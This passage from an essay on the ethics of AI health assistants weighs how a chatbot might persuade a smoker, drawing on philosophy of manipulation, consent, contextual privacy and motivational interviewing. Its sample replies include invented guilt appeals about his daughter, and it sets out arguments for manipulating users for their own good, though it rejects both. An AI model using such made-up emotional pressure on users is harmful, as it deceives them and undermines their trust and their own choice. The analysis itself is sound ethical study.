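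Even though the smoker has excellent reasons to quit, a message is manipulative if the sender chose it without any concern for showing him those reasons. Well-meaning people can therefore manipulate. Klenk mentions parents of small children and officials who arrange choices for the public's benefit. They care whether people have good reasons to act but choose the method that works best.

Reply F tells the man nothing about why he should quit, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose it except for its expected effect. E at least mentions something he might care about, and D plainly states a reason. But even D would count as manipulation if the operator had chosen it only because it produced the most quitting, and would have been equally willing to use a sentence that told him nothing. A software system that learns which messages change behaviour, and gets no other instruction, selects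 messages in this way, whether or not they give the user a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out content and notifications and ends up with ones that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. By this standard, a designer who makes the "call a stop-smoking service" button green because people press green buttons may well be a manipulator. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. So calling D manipulative in his sense doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

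### An open guilt trip

The philosopher Anne Barnhill devised a case on which these accounts disagree, and Klenk uses it to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that if she goes, he and her mother will be "sick with fear". He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip.

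Mike conceals nothing, so on the hidden-influence account he hasn't manipulated her. Nor has he on Noggle's 1996 account, because he sincerely thinks her guilt is appropriate. If the test is whether her guilt is in fact appropriate, he does manipulate her, since an adult doesn't wrong her parents by visiting New York. Klenk also counts the case as manipulation, although one could object that the parents' fear is a reason of sorts and that Mike does reveal it to her. On that view, the verdict depends on whether he would have said whatever worked.

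| What makes influence manipulative | D | E | F | Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty belief or emotion, by the sender's own lights | Not if sincere | Not if sincere | Not if sincere | No |
| A faulty belief or emotion, judged by the facts | Only if he never smokes near Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Depends on what the app conceals | Depends on what the app conceals | Depends on what the app conceals | No |
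| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why the operator chose it | Probably | Almost certainly | Yes |

Most people would probably say that Mike manipulates Janice, which counts in favour of judging by the facts. But part of what he does wrong over the weekend is to repeat himself, and repetition matters little in any of these accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other views, on which manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Nagging and emotional blackmail, for example, make it unpleasant to refuse and need not trick anyone. In his more recent theory, from 2025, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by treating each as a way of inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets someone to act against his own better judgement. The second may be true of Janice, if she still thought on the Sunday evening that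 she ought to go.

### Leverage, offers and threats in medicine

Medical writers have paid more attention to pressure. In 2008, Szmukler and Appelbaum ranked compulsion, such as admitting someone to hospital against his will, above even threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good example of leverage, from an early book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward.

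An assistant that said "I'd be so disappointed if you smoked today" would be copying that doctor, and this might work on a user who had grown attached to the assistant. The pressure in E is harder to answer because the smoker can't settle anything with Ana in a chat window, and she may not be upset at all. A patient can at least talk to an upset doctor, who may relent.

Whether a proposal is an inducement or a threat depends on how the person ought to be treated in the first place, according to the theory that Szmukler and Appelbaum adopt and *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* sets out. "Take your medication or you can't leave the hospital" is a threat to a voluntary patient, who has a right to go. It is an inducement to a patient whom a court has committed for six weeks and whom the hospital is letting out early on that condition. Likewise, an insurer that charges smokers more is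 either rewarding quitters or threatening smokers, depending on what premium smokers ought to be charged to begin with. None of the six replies gets as far up the ladder as inducements or threats. Reply E is only a prediction, since the assistant won't do anything to Ana if he keeps smoking.

In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) thinks that medical ethics has relied too much on such categories. Everything between rational argument and coercion used to be called "manipulation", including a professor's offer of extra credit to students who attend a lecture. She divides this middle ground into influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, such as a default option he doesn't notice, and influence that works against it through emotion, desire or social pressure, usually with his knowledge. E and F are of the second kind. But she denies that this makes them wrong, and proposes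 two sets of questions instead.

One set of questions is about autonomy, which here means a person's ability to shape his own life. Does the influence block his options or make them much harder to choose? Does he know that someone is trying to influence him, and how? What does he think of it, or what would he think if he knew? The other set is about the relationship. What could he reasonably expect from the person influencing him, and what does that person owe him? Would the influence damage the relationship by implying that he is stupid, weak or inferior?

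Her best example for the relationship questions is two doctors who show a patient the same frightening video of what may happen without surgery. One thinks the video will help the patient appreciate the consequences more deeply than a conversation would. The other thinks the patient is an idiot who will only respond to fear, and the patient can tell. Only the second doctor does something wrong. A chatbot may have no attitude for the smoker to detect, but people read attitudes into sentences anyway, and it is hard not to hear contempt in F.

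Blumenthal-Barby also writes that she expects her mother to exaggerate the dangers of smoking but expects her physician to be straightforward. She wouldn't mind a one-sided reminder from the physician about exercise, though. The man with the cough asked a medical question, so the assistant's role is closer to the physician's. A coaching app he installed because it promised to nag him would have more latitude, at least about the things he asked it to nag him about.

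### Harm to Ana and Ana's grief

D and E both mention Ana, but they are different kinds of reason rather than a mild and a strong version of the same appeal. D is about something her father may be doing to her, since smoke in the home can harm Ana whether or not he ever gets ill. E is about what she would feel if he harmed himself. Her feelings matter, but in E they are a means of getting him to look after his own lungs.

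One way to tell which kind of reason a sender has in mind is to see how the sender responds when the man finds another way to address it. Suppose he answers D by saying that he only ever smokes at work. If the concern was Ana's exposure to smoke, that deals with most of it, and the assistant should say so. If the assistant instead moves straight to how sad Ana would be at his funeral, it probably mentioned her exposure only to influence him. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers".

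The difference changes what an assistant may say. Parents owe their children protection from harm, and an outsider can point out a danger to a child without first asking whether her father wants to discuss his health. This isn't paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choice for his own good, because the warning is for Ana's good. Some guilt would also be fitting if he has been smoking beside her. But D must still meet the same requirements of truth and proportion, so the assistant may not say "You're poisoning your daughter".

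When the appeal is to grief, the man is mainly risking his own life. People generally let each other do that, even when they have children. We don't usually tell a father who climbs mountains that his daughter will blame herself. A parent probably has some duty not to take needless risks, so grief has some relevance. But reasonable people disagree about how strong that duty is, so it is very hard to say how much guilt would be proportionate.

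The assistant can tell him how his smoke affects Ana, but it shouldn't bring up how she would grieve if he died just to win the argument. This is open to a serious objection, since losing her father might be far worse for Ana than breathing some of his smoke. But he may not know how smoke affects children, so telling him could change his mind by giving him information. He already knows she would miss him, so telling him that a child grieves for a dead parent gives him almost no information, and most of its force is pressure. If he raises the subject himself, the assistant can discuss it honestly.

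### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose three men receive reply E. One quits smoking, one ignores it, and one feels terrible, smokes more and deletes the app. Only the third man suffers an outcome harm, a bad result of the influence for the person's health, money, mood or relationships. But all three suffer a process harm, a wrong in how someone tried to influence them, because the reply used guilt the facts didn't support. The man who quit has the same complaint about that as the other two.

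An outcome harm can also occur without a process harm. Reply A is fair, but it might frighten an anxious man so much that he avoids having a chest X-ray.

Susser and colleagues draw a similar distinction for online manipulation, arguing that it can damage people's economic interests but harms their autonomy more deeply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone defends the view that manipulating someone for his own benefit is never wrong at all, which would follow if only bad outcomes mattered. Philosophers agree less about what the process harm is. Sarah Buss doubts that it has much to do with autonomy, because the target still makes a choice and people often welcome some manipulation, for instance in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. But a patient who asks about a cough presumably has a right to honest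 medical information, so E is open to criticism on her view too.

An operator therefore has to check for any outcome harms by tracking what happens to users, and for process harms by reviewing the wording of its messages and how it chose them. A company that measures only quit rates won't find process harms.

### Does a good aim excuse the means?

On most of these accounts, an appeal with a good aim can still be manipulation. For Noggle, it is manipulation if the sender moves the man's guilt away from where it should be, even if his lungs benefit. Barnhill's definition is more lenient, since it covers only influence that leads people astray in ways that are typically or probably not in their interest. But even if making a man feel undeserved guilt for his own good isn't manipulation under this definition, it may still be wrong.

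Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and most people would approve. A common view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but special circumstances can cancel that presumption and sufficiently good reasons can outweigh it. If the presumption is outweighed but not cancelled, the interrogator should still use an honest method if he has one that works.

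One argument for manipulating the smoker is that the benefit is large. Quitting at 46 could give him years of extra life, and a moment of exaggerated guilt is a small harm by comparison. Another is that many smokers act against their own judgement each time they light a cigarette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to be supporting her own decision. Blumenthal-Barby gives a related example of a patient who hesitates over a psychiatric drug without which he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. His doctor mentions the risks in between the benefits so that they stand out less. This infringes his autonomy now to preserve it later, and she thinks it can be justified. Finally, the smoker may be grateful in ten years.

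These arguments are weaker for the man with the cough than they first appear. The benefit counts only if E achieves more than an honest message would, and the evidence on guilt appeals gives little reason to expect that. Tonya had made a decision that her friend could support, but the man has only said that he wants to keep up with Ana at football. If he decides to quit and wants the assistant to be tough with him, he can say so, which raises the question of consent.

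His future gratitude is also hard to interpret. Blumenthal-Barby points out that whether a patient would endorse an influence depends on how one describes it. A patient might object to "your surgeon quoted survival rates to make you more likely to agree" but accept "your surgeon quoted survival rates so as not to frighten you". Similarly, the smoker may be glad that the app helped him quit but angry to learn that it made up a claim about his daughter. The men on whom E failed are also unlikely to send feedback.

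The assistant may also be wrong about what is good for him. He may not have told it that his wife died in March, or that he is barely managing to stay off alcohol and has decided to deal with cigarettes next year. Honest advice may be wrong too, but it gives him something to correct. If the assistant recommends quitting this week and explains why, he can tell it about the alcohol, whereas if it makes him feel that he is failing Ana, he may comply or close the app without mentioning the alcohol. The philosopher Massimo Renzo objects that even when the aim is correct, a manipulator who adopts your goal still doesn't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

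Manipulation can also damage trust. A man who discovers that the assistant exaggerated about Ana has reason to doubt what it told him about his cough, including when to see a doctor. He might never find out that an uncle exaggerated once, but a widely used assistant follows written rules and talks to millions of people who can compare screenshots. A policy of manipulating users for their own good would be hard to keep secret, and trying to hide it would make it worse.

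The number of people an assistant reaches also affects how much harm its mistakes can do. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses the term "aggravating factor" for something that can make online manipulation more effective or its effects worse, and an assistant's reach is a plausible example. Reaching more people also multiplies the benefits and lets an operator measure harms that no single relative could detect. This supports testing fair messages on many people, but it doesn't show that the operator needs unfair ones.

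A last defence is that the assistant has to phrase things somehow, and every phrasing pushes people one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

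On balance, a good aim doesn't excuse E or F. An emergency might be different, but with a smoking habit the assistant has time to ask the man a question or offer him nicotine replacement, and it can do either without deceiving or shaming him.

### Five questions to ask about a message

A rule-writer doesn't have to choose between the theories before deciding about a particular message. Five questions cover most of what they object to:

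1. Is it true? A guess about someone's feelings is not a fact, so E fails.
2. Is it relevant to this person and this decision? D fails if the man never smokes near Ana.
3. Is it proportionate? The feeling it is likely to cause should match what he has actually done or risked. F fails, and so does E.
4. Is it open? The operator should be able to tell him why he got this message, and where any personal detail came from, without embarrassment.
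5. Is he free to refuse? He should be able to say no or ignore it, get the same help as before, and not hear it again the next evening.

The operator should reject a false message whatever its other merits. The remaining questions are matters of degree, and two careful people may disagree about whether the guilt in D is proportionate. The operator would do better to ask these questions first, discard the unfair messages and then test the rest. If it first finds the sentence that makes the most people quit and then looks for a way to justify it, it is being indifferent in Klenk's sense.

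Reply C, the question about keeping up with Ana at football, does well on most of this, provided the assistant drops the subject if he answers "no". It is weakest on openness, because he may not know that the assistant kept the remark or would use it this way.

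## What the user has agreed to

Reply C would be much easier to defend if the smoker had agreed to hear his remark about football again, but agreement can take very different forms. He may have accepted terms of service without reading them, or installed a product that promised to coach him. He may have said yes when the assistant asked whether it could bring up his family, or told it, "Remind me of Ana when I want a cigarette." The table lists the weakest form of consent first.

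| What he did | What it permits | What it leaves open | How he can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the terms of service | Storing and processing what he types | Whether a remark about his family may come back as a reason to quit | Delete the memory or close the account |
| Chose a coaching product | Unprompted advice about the habit he wants to change | Whether his family is part of the coaching | Pause the coaching and keep the other features |
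| Said yes to "May I bring up your family?" | Mentioning them when the talk turns to smoking | Which relatives, and for how long | Say no at any time |
| Gave a standing instruction | The reminder he described, at the moments he named | Whether "stop" counts if he says it during a craving | Tell the assistant to stop |

None of this makes reply E acceptable. A man who asks the assistant to be merciless may get blunter language, but his request doesn't make it true that Ana will blame herself.

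### Terms of service and stored memories

Terms of service are a poor guide to what a user expects. Helen Nissenbaum, who co-developed the theory that manipulation is hidden influence, argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that clearer privacy policies would not fix this, because they still assume that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. The smoker could not have considered the party or the cough when he opened his account, because neither had happened yet.

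Switching on a memory feature is a slightly clearer choice, but users seldom choose what it saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people who had donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something; ChatGPT saved the rest automatically. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some indirect ones. They also found health information in the memories of 35% of the users, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. Users can review and delete entries, so withdrawal is easy for those who know that entries have been saved.

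Even a user who wanted the assistant to remember things has not agreed to every use of what it remembers. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the disease. The survivor tells a chatbot about fearing the cancer will return, and later asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Nobody has broken the law at any step. European data protection law restricts using personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but KC and colleagues think this covers only part of the problem.

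### Party plans in medical advice

Nissenbaum's alternative, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), is that the norms of the setting where someone shared information still apply to it afterwards. A use that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) describes each norm by the people involved, the type of information and the "transmission principle", the terms on which the information passes from one person to another. For example, a bank obtains a mortgage applicant's credit report on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Other information passes in confidence or because the law requires it, so control by the person concerned is only one possible principle.

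She uses "context" to mean a part of social life, such as health care, family life or work. She rejects the idea that a platform or business model is a context, since companies could then set the norms to suit themselves. This matters for an assistant because people use the same chat window to plan a party and to ask about a cough.

Reply C, "You said you want to keep up with Ana at football", fits the norms fairly well. The smoker gave football as a reason to quit in a conversation about quitting, and the assistant repeats it in another conversation about his health. The fit isn't perfect, because this time he asked about a cough, not cigarettes. Reply D, "You're Ana's father, so you should know that smoke at home harms children", draws on something he said to get help with a party. That is awkward because D also warns of a danger to a child, but the assistant can give the warning without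 using the memory. It can ask whether any children live with him, or tell every smoker that smoke at home harms children.

Contextual integrity doesn't rule out every new use of information. Nissenbaum asks how the new use affects the people involved, whether it is fair, and whether it serves the purposes of the context, which in health care include preventing disease. An operator could argue that using Ana's name serves that purpose. But Nissenbaum points out that patients may avoid diagnosis if too many people can see their records. A man who finds his party plans in his medical advice might likewise stop telling the assistant things, including his symptoms.

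The harder problem is that people have barely begun to form norms for assistants. If a friend who helped with the party mentioned Ana when the user coughed, nobody would call it a breach of privacy, but the same remark from a clinic's receptionist would seem odd. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that applications of contextual integrity often only block a fixed set of sensitive facts. Such a filter would probably block a diagnosis but not a daughter's name.

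Interviews give some idea of what users expect. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants (*When Disability Disclosure Travels*, 2026). Seven liked not having to repeat themselves. But assistants also brought up stored details where they didn't belong. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water in the evening, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. Another participant didn't know that assistants have a memory until the interview.

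Two participants judged such reminders by whether they were relevant, and one of them also wanted the assistant to explain why it was bringing something up. Twelve people talking about disability can't show how fathers feel about an assistant using their daughters' names, but both tests are easy to apply to C. It would do better if it began, "When we talked about quitting, you said..." An assistant can also fail the smoker by using too little of what it remembers, for example by ignoring football when he asks for help with quitting. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) describes tests that check whether a model brings memories into unrelated topics and whether it still uses them where they help.

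### Choosing a coach

A man who installs a stop-smoking app has agreed to unprompted messages about smoking, but not obviously to messages about his family. A running coach may shout at him about his pace, but that doesn't entitle her to bring up his marriage. The app could settle this at sign-up by asking for his reasons to quit and telling him that it will repeat them. If he then types "my daughter", he has agreed to let the app cite her as a reason to quit.

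The user's agreement covers the habit he signed up to change and little else. One person interviewed by Taheri and colleagues kept a nutrition persona and a mental-health persona in the same assistant. When this person asked the ordinary assistant about dinner with a friend, it objected that the plan didn't suit the diet. The person's reaction was "I'm not asking the diet one!"

A user should be able to stop the coaching without losing anything else. If he must keep the app to get a lower insurance premium, keeping it is weak evidence that he accepts its methods.

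### Asking first

An assistant helping a man quit smoking could ask, "May I bring up your family?" This is better than guessing from a sign-up form what he has agreed to, but it is rather vague, because a yes could cover his daughter's football or his father's death from emphysema. The assistant could instead ask, "When we talked about quitting, you mentioned your daughter. Is it all right if I bring that up when we talk about smoking?" He shouldn't have to give a reason for saying no, and the assistant should treat a change of subject as a no.

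Operators may worry that asking users for permission first would make an appeal less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", and researchers have since tested the idea.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, used a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what treatment a person would want if they became too ill to say. The answers were already ticked, favouring prolonging life for some participants and comfort for others. Among people who learned about the defaults only afterwards, 46.9% chose comfort on the average treatment question when it was the default, compared with 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among those who knew beforehand, the gap was 10 points. The warning seems to have reduced the default's effect without eliminating it, at least among alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and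 readers of the *New York Times*, who are better educated than most people.

Later studies have mostly found that nudges lose even less of their effect when people are told about them. In laboratory experiments by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), telling people about a default donation to an environmental cause did not significantly change their choices or make them feel more pressured, according to Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024). *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Nudges changed behaviour slightly more when people knew about them (g = 0.12), but two of the three corrections for missing or small studies reduced the difference to about zero. For health choices the estimate was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.28.

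This is only indirect evidence about family appeals. About 88% of the results concern defaults such as the ticked boxes, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The closest match to reply C is a moral appeal to give to charity, which Gråd and colleagues tested in experiments that Michaelsen also describes. Disclosing the appeal made no difference, but disclosing a default in the same experiments cut the share of people who donated from 62% to 50%. Many participants across the studies also misunderstood the disclosures. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had been told.

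Asking permission also differs from disclosure, because participants only learned that a nudge was there, whereas the smoker can refuse the message. Asking first will therefore reduce the number of people who receive the appeal, but there is little sign that it would weaken the appeal for those who agree. Telling people afterwards looks worse than asking first. Michaelsen cites studies in which people thought less of whoever had nudged them when they found out later, and others in which telling them in advance did not have this effect.

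An appeal can keep working on people who never agreed to it, so an operator can't treat its continued success as consent. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, suggest that people who keep following a nudge once they know how it works are signalling that they don't object to the choice. But in the experiment with the ticked boxes, a gap of 11 points remained when participants learned about the default and filled in the form again with nothing ticked. They knew by then that the researchers had assigned the defaults at random, so it is hard to read the gap as approval.

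### "Stop mentioning her"

A smoker who tells the assistant, "Remind me of Ana when I want a cigarette," has given the strongest form of consent because he chose both the reason and the moment himself. Suppose he later writes that he badly wants a cigarette. The assistant reminds him of Ana, and he answers, "Stop mentioning her."

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed such conflicts in his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). People often try to bind their later selves, for instance by asking for a hotel room without a television because they know they would watch the late film. When the plan needs a helper, philosophers call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero whose crew tied him to the mast and ignored his pleas for release. Under the definition used in *Binding the Self* (2023), the helper agrees both to hold the person to his earlier plan and to ignore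 his later attempt to cancel it. The smoker has asked only for a reminder. Unless he added "even if I tell you to stop", he made an ordinary request, which ends when he withdraws it.

If he did add those words, there is a case for holding him to them. Schelling observes that we feel guilty when we give a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. When a friend has asked us while sober to restrain him when he is drunk, we usually feel bound to the sober man, who will want an explanation the next day. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends these agreements for people with severe episodic mental illness by arguing that competence comes in degrees. A patient may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still be less competent than when he signed. A man in the middle of a craving may also be less competent than when he made his request, and he is sending exactly the message he predicted.

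The standard objection to Ulysses contracts is that they are paternalistic. *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003) explains that they override what a legally competent person wants now in favour of what he wanted before. A man who craves nicotine can usually still decide what he wants to talk about. Schelling admits that the people who judge such cases aren't impartial. He writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so the self who wants to stay in bed has no say. The operator of a stop-smoking service has a similar bias against the self who wants to smoke.

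*Binding the Self* proposes that the earlier wish has authority only if it better expresses the values the person still holds at the later time. A close friend might be able to apply this test, but the assistant has only three words to go on. The user may have written them because of a craving, or because Ana moved away with her mother last week.

An assistant should follow the user's later wish. When he says "Stop mentioning her", he is rejecting the reminders about Ana, but he may still want to quit, so the assistant can drop them and suggest a nicotine lozenge. Wrongly following the later wish would also do far less harm here than in psychiatry, where it may lead to a relapse into severe illness. A workable default is to stop at the first request, confirm this in one sentence and go on helping. The reminders then stay off in every conversation until he turns them back on. The assistant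 can still take his earlier wishes into account by asking, when he first requests the reminders, what it should do if he says "stop" during a craving. If he chooses "check once that I mean it", it may check once.

### "He would thank us later"

An operator without any of these permissions might rely instead on hypothetical consent, the claim that the smoker would agree if he thought clearly, or will be grateful one day. Schelling describes a scene from a film of *Moby-Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs his crew not to cauterise the stump of his leg. Three sailors hold him down anyway, and he shows no resentment afterwards. Hardly anyone would blame the sailors, but they had to act at once and had no gentler treatment to offer. An assistant talking to a smoker has time to try gentler methods.

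Guessing what someone would agree to makes sense when nobody can ask him, as with an unconscious patient. The assistant can ask the smoker, because he is typing to it. An operator that prefers to guess may suspect that he would say no. His gratitude for one message would not give the assistant permission to send another.

Surveys of what users would accept are still useful. If most users say they would hate a certain kind of message, the operator has a good reason to drop it. If most say they would welcome it, the operator can offer it and let each user choose.

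### Ana's side of it

Ana has not agreed to anything, whatever her father agrees to. Researchers call this a problem of interdependent privacy, because one person's privacy depends on what other people share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the main subject of a piece of information from the secondary subjects, whom it also describes and who may know nothing about it. In the note about football, the smoker is the main subject and Ana is a secondary one. Seven of the eight language models tested on invented scenarios scored below 74% at identifying secondary subjects. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are now old, so current assistants may do much better.

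Repeating Ana's name to her own father reveals nothing new about her, so C does her privacy little harm. The greater risk is what the company stores about her and how else it uses that information. A note with just "daughter, football" would serve the purpose without her name or age. The assistant also mustn't pass on what Ana tells it. If she borrows the family tablet and asks whether Dad is going to die, repeating her question to him would be very effective, but she didn't ask it for him to see.

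Whether the assistant is using Ana is a separate question. People often mention their children to doctors without asking them first, and the smoker is entitled to talk about his wish to play football with her. Reply E does use her, and this could affect her, because a man who reads that his daughter will blame herself might ask her whether she does, and an eight-year-old shouldn't have to answer that question.

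### Children and people with impaired capacity

Sometimes the user is a child, say a 15-year-old who vapes. His parents may have agreed to the account, but that doesn't settle which appeals the assistant may use on him. They may be the ones who want it to tell him how much his mother cries. He depends on them for money and a home, so an appeal to their feelings puts more pressure on him than it would on most adults. A cautious rule would let him bring up his family but bar the assistant from bringing them up from memory. The assistant should also respect his refusal of an appeal, even though his consent alone isn't enough to allow one.

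The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a rough consensus under which doctors defer to adults who have the mental capacity to make the decision in question. When a patient has lost that capacity, someone else has to decide, and can learn from an advance directive what the patient wanted. A man with dementia might have written, while he was well, that he would like his medication reminders to mention his granddaughter. His instruction deserves more weight than the smoker's, because he can no longer think it over and revise it. But if her name now upsets him, perhaps because he believes she is missing, the assistant should stop using it. If he left no instruction, his wife may have to judge what he would have wanted, and hypothetical consent is then the best available.

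People can also lose the capacity to make decisions temporarily, for example when they are drunk. If a drunk man types "be as brutal as you like", the assistant should ask him again in the morning, but if he types "stop", it should stop. An assistant can rarely judge someone's capacity from a few lines of text, and outside an emergency it doesn't need to before obeying a "stop". If it obeys one by mistake, the man misses a reminder, but if it accepts a yes by mistake, he is exposed to pressure he may be unable to resist.

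## Drawing out the user's own reasons

Reply B, "What would make quitting worth it to you?", avoids much of the trouble over consent, because the smoker decides whether to mention Ana. Counsellors ask similar questions to draw out people's reasons in motivational interviewing, a method long used with drinkers and smokers. Several research groups have built chatbots that use it. Critics of the method think that a counsellor who chooses which of a person's remarks to repeat may be steering him without his noticing.

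### How the method works

The American psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983. *The evolution of motivational interviewing* (Miller, 2023) traces the method to an unexpected result in a trial of treatments for problem drinking. The treatments worked about equally well, but clients' outcomes varied depending on which of the nine therapists they saw. The therapists' skill at understanding clients and reflecting that understanding back accounted for two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. Nine therapists are too few for a precise figure, but the result drew Miller's attention to how therapists talk.

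The method suits people who are ambivalent, meaning they want to change but also want to carry on as they are. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) puts more than half of all smokers in this group. If someone else lists the reasons for quitting, an ambivalent smoker can easily reply with the reasons against, and he then hears himself arguing for cigarettes. The counsellor tries to get him to make the case for quitting instead.

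*Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* (Black and Helgason, 2018) describes four core skills. An open question, such as reply B, invites him to think and can't be answered with "yes" or "no". An affirmation gives him credit for something real, for example "You went nine days without one last spring, and that's hard." A reflection restates what he seems to mean, so that he can hear it and correct it. It may reword his remark or connect it with something else he has said. A summary collects several of his remarks and gives him a chance to add to them.

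While using these skills, the counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything the person says in favour of changing. Miller sorts it by strength. A man who smokes might express a desire ("I want to keep up with her") or an ability ("I could probably manage without one at home"), give a reason, or say that he needs to change. Statements that commit him to changing ("I'll stop on Monday") or report a step he has already taken ("I've thrown out the ashtrays") are stronger. The opposite, sustain talk, comes in the same forms ("I can't get through a shift without one"). In studies that compared the two, sustain talk tended to predict the outcome better than change talk. So a counsellor who provokes a man into defending his smoking may do more harm than a few encouraging remarks can undo.

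The counsellor also wants him to notice any gap between what he values and what he does. *Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 1994), a paper on the method's ethics, describes this as making the inconsistency stand out. The counsellor asks what matters to him, lets him describe his smoking, and puts the two side by side in his own words. Reply F, "A good father would have quit by now", also points to a gap, but it is a judgment he can only accept or reject.

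The University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a short guide for practitioners, advises them to start planning only when the person shows signs of being ready. *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* (Miller and Rollnick, 2009) describes a trial whose manual told therapists to end a single session by writing a plan with every drug user, whether or not they were ready. About two-thirds of the clients coped well and, as a group, stayed almost completely off drugs for a year. The others' commitment grew during the session but fell back to zero when planning began, and they kept using drugs, though about half as often as before. They may have been harder to help in any case. Still, an operator that makes its assistant end every chat about smoking by asking for a quit date is repeating the manual's mistake.

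### The same question in two conversations

Suppose the assistant has dealt with the cough and asks what would make quitting worth it. The man says he doesn't know, then adds that Ana wants him to play football with her on Saturdays, but he has to stop after ten minutes. The assistant replies, "You'd like to last longer than ten minutes with her." He says he would, but a cigarette is the only break he gets at work. "So smoking gives you a break at work, but it also makes it harder to play with Ana," the assistant writes. "What, if anything, would you like to change?" He says he might start with the cigarettes he smokes at home. The assistant asks whether he wants to hear what helps people do that, and he says yes.

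The assistant has given him no reasons of its own. It has included his point about work, which he would probably have repeated if the assistant had ignored it, and it hasn't treated "might" as a promise.

Suppose the conversation begins the same way, but when he says he has to stop playing after ten minutes, the assistant replies, "So smoking is taking you away from Ana." He answers that he sees her every evening and that most of the other dads don't play at all. The assistant says that Ana must notice when he has to stop. He writes, "You don't know my daughter. I asked about a cough."

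The conversation starts to go wrong at "So smoking is taking you away from Ana." He had said only that he gets out of breath, and the assistant's apparent reflection implies that he neglects his daughter. He now has to defend himself as a father, and he stops talking about what he would like to change. The next remark is worse because it guesses at a child's feelings, much like reply E. Miller distinguishes "sustain talk", which is about the change, from "discord", which is about the relationship with the counsellor and often contains the word "you". "You don't know my daughter" is discord, and more facts about smoking won't repair it. The assistant would do better to admit that he is right and go back to the cough.

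An assistant can add to what the user said when reflecting it back, because good reflections often include a connection he hadn't made. A good test is whether he would probably answer, "Yes, that's what I meant." The assistant shouldn't add a fault that he hasn't admitted. If he does blame himself, like Mark, who called himself a selfish dad, the assistant can reflect that the smoking bothers him without agreeing that he is selfish.

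### Is this covert steering?

Even in the conversation that goes well, the assistant steers the man somewhat. He made one remark for quitting and one against it. The assistant mentioned Saturdays last and then asked what he would like to change, which made quitting the easier subject to talk about. If it had instead asked how he would get through a shift without his breaks, he might have talked himself out of quitting.

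Miller and Rollnick acknowledge that the counsellor deliberately responds to some kinds of remark more than others. They say this sets their method apart from Carl Rogers's client-centred counselling, on which they drew heavily. They add that Rogers would have hated the idea, although one of his own students published findings suggesting that Rogers did it too.

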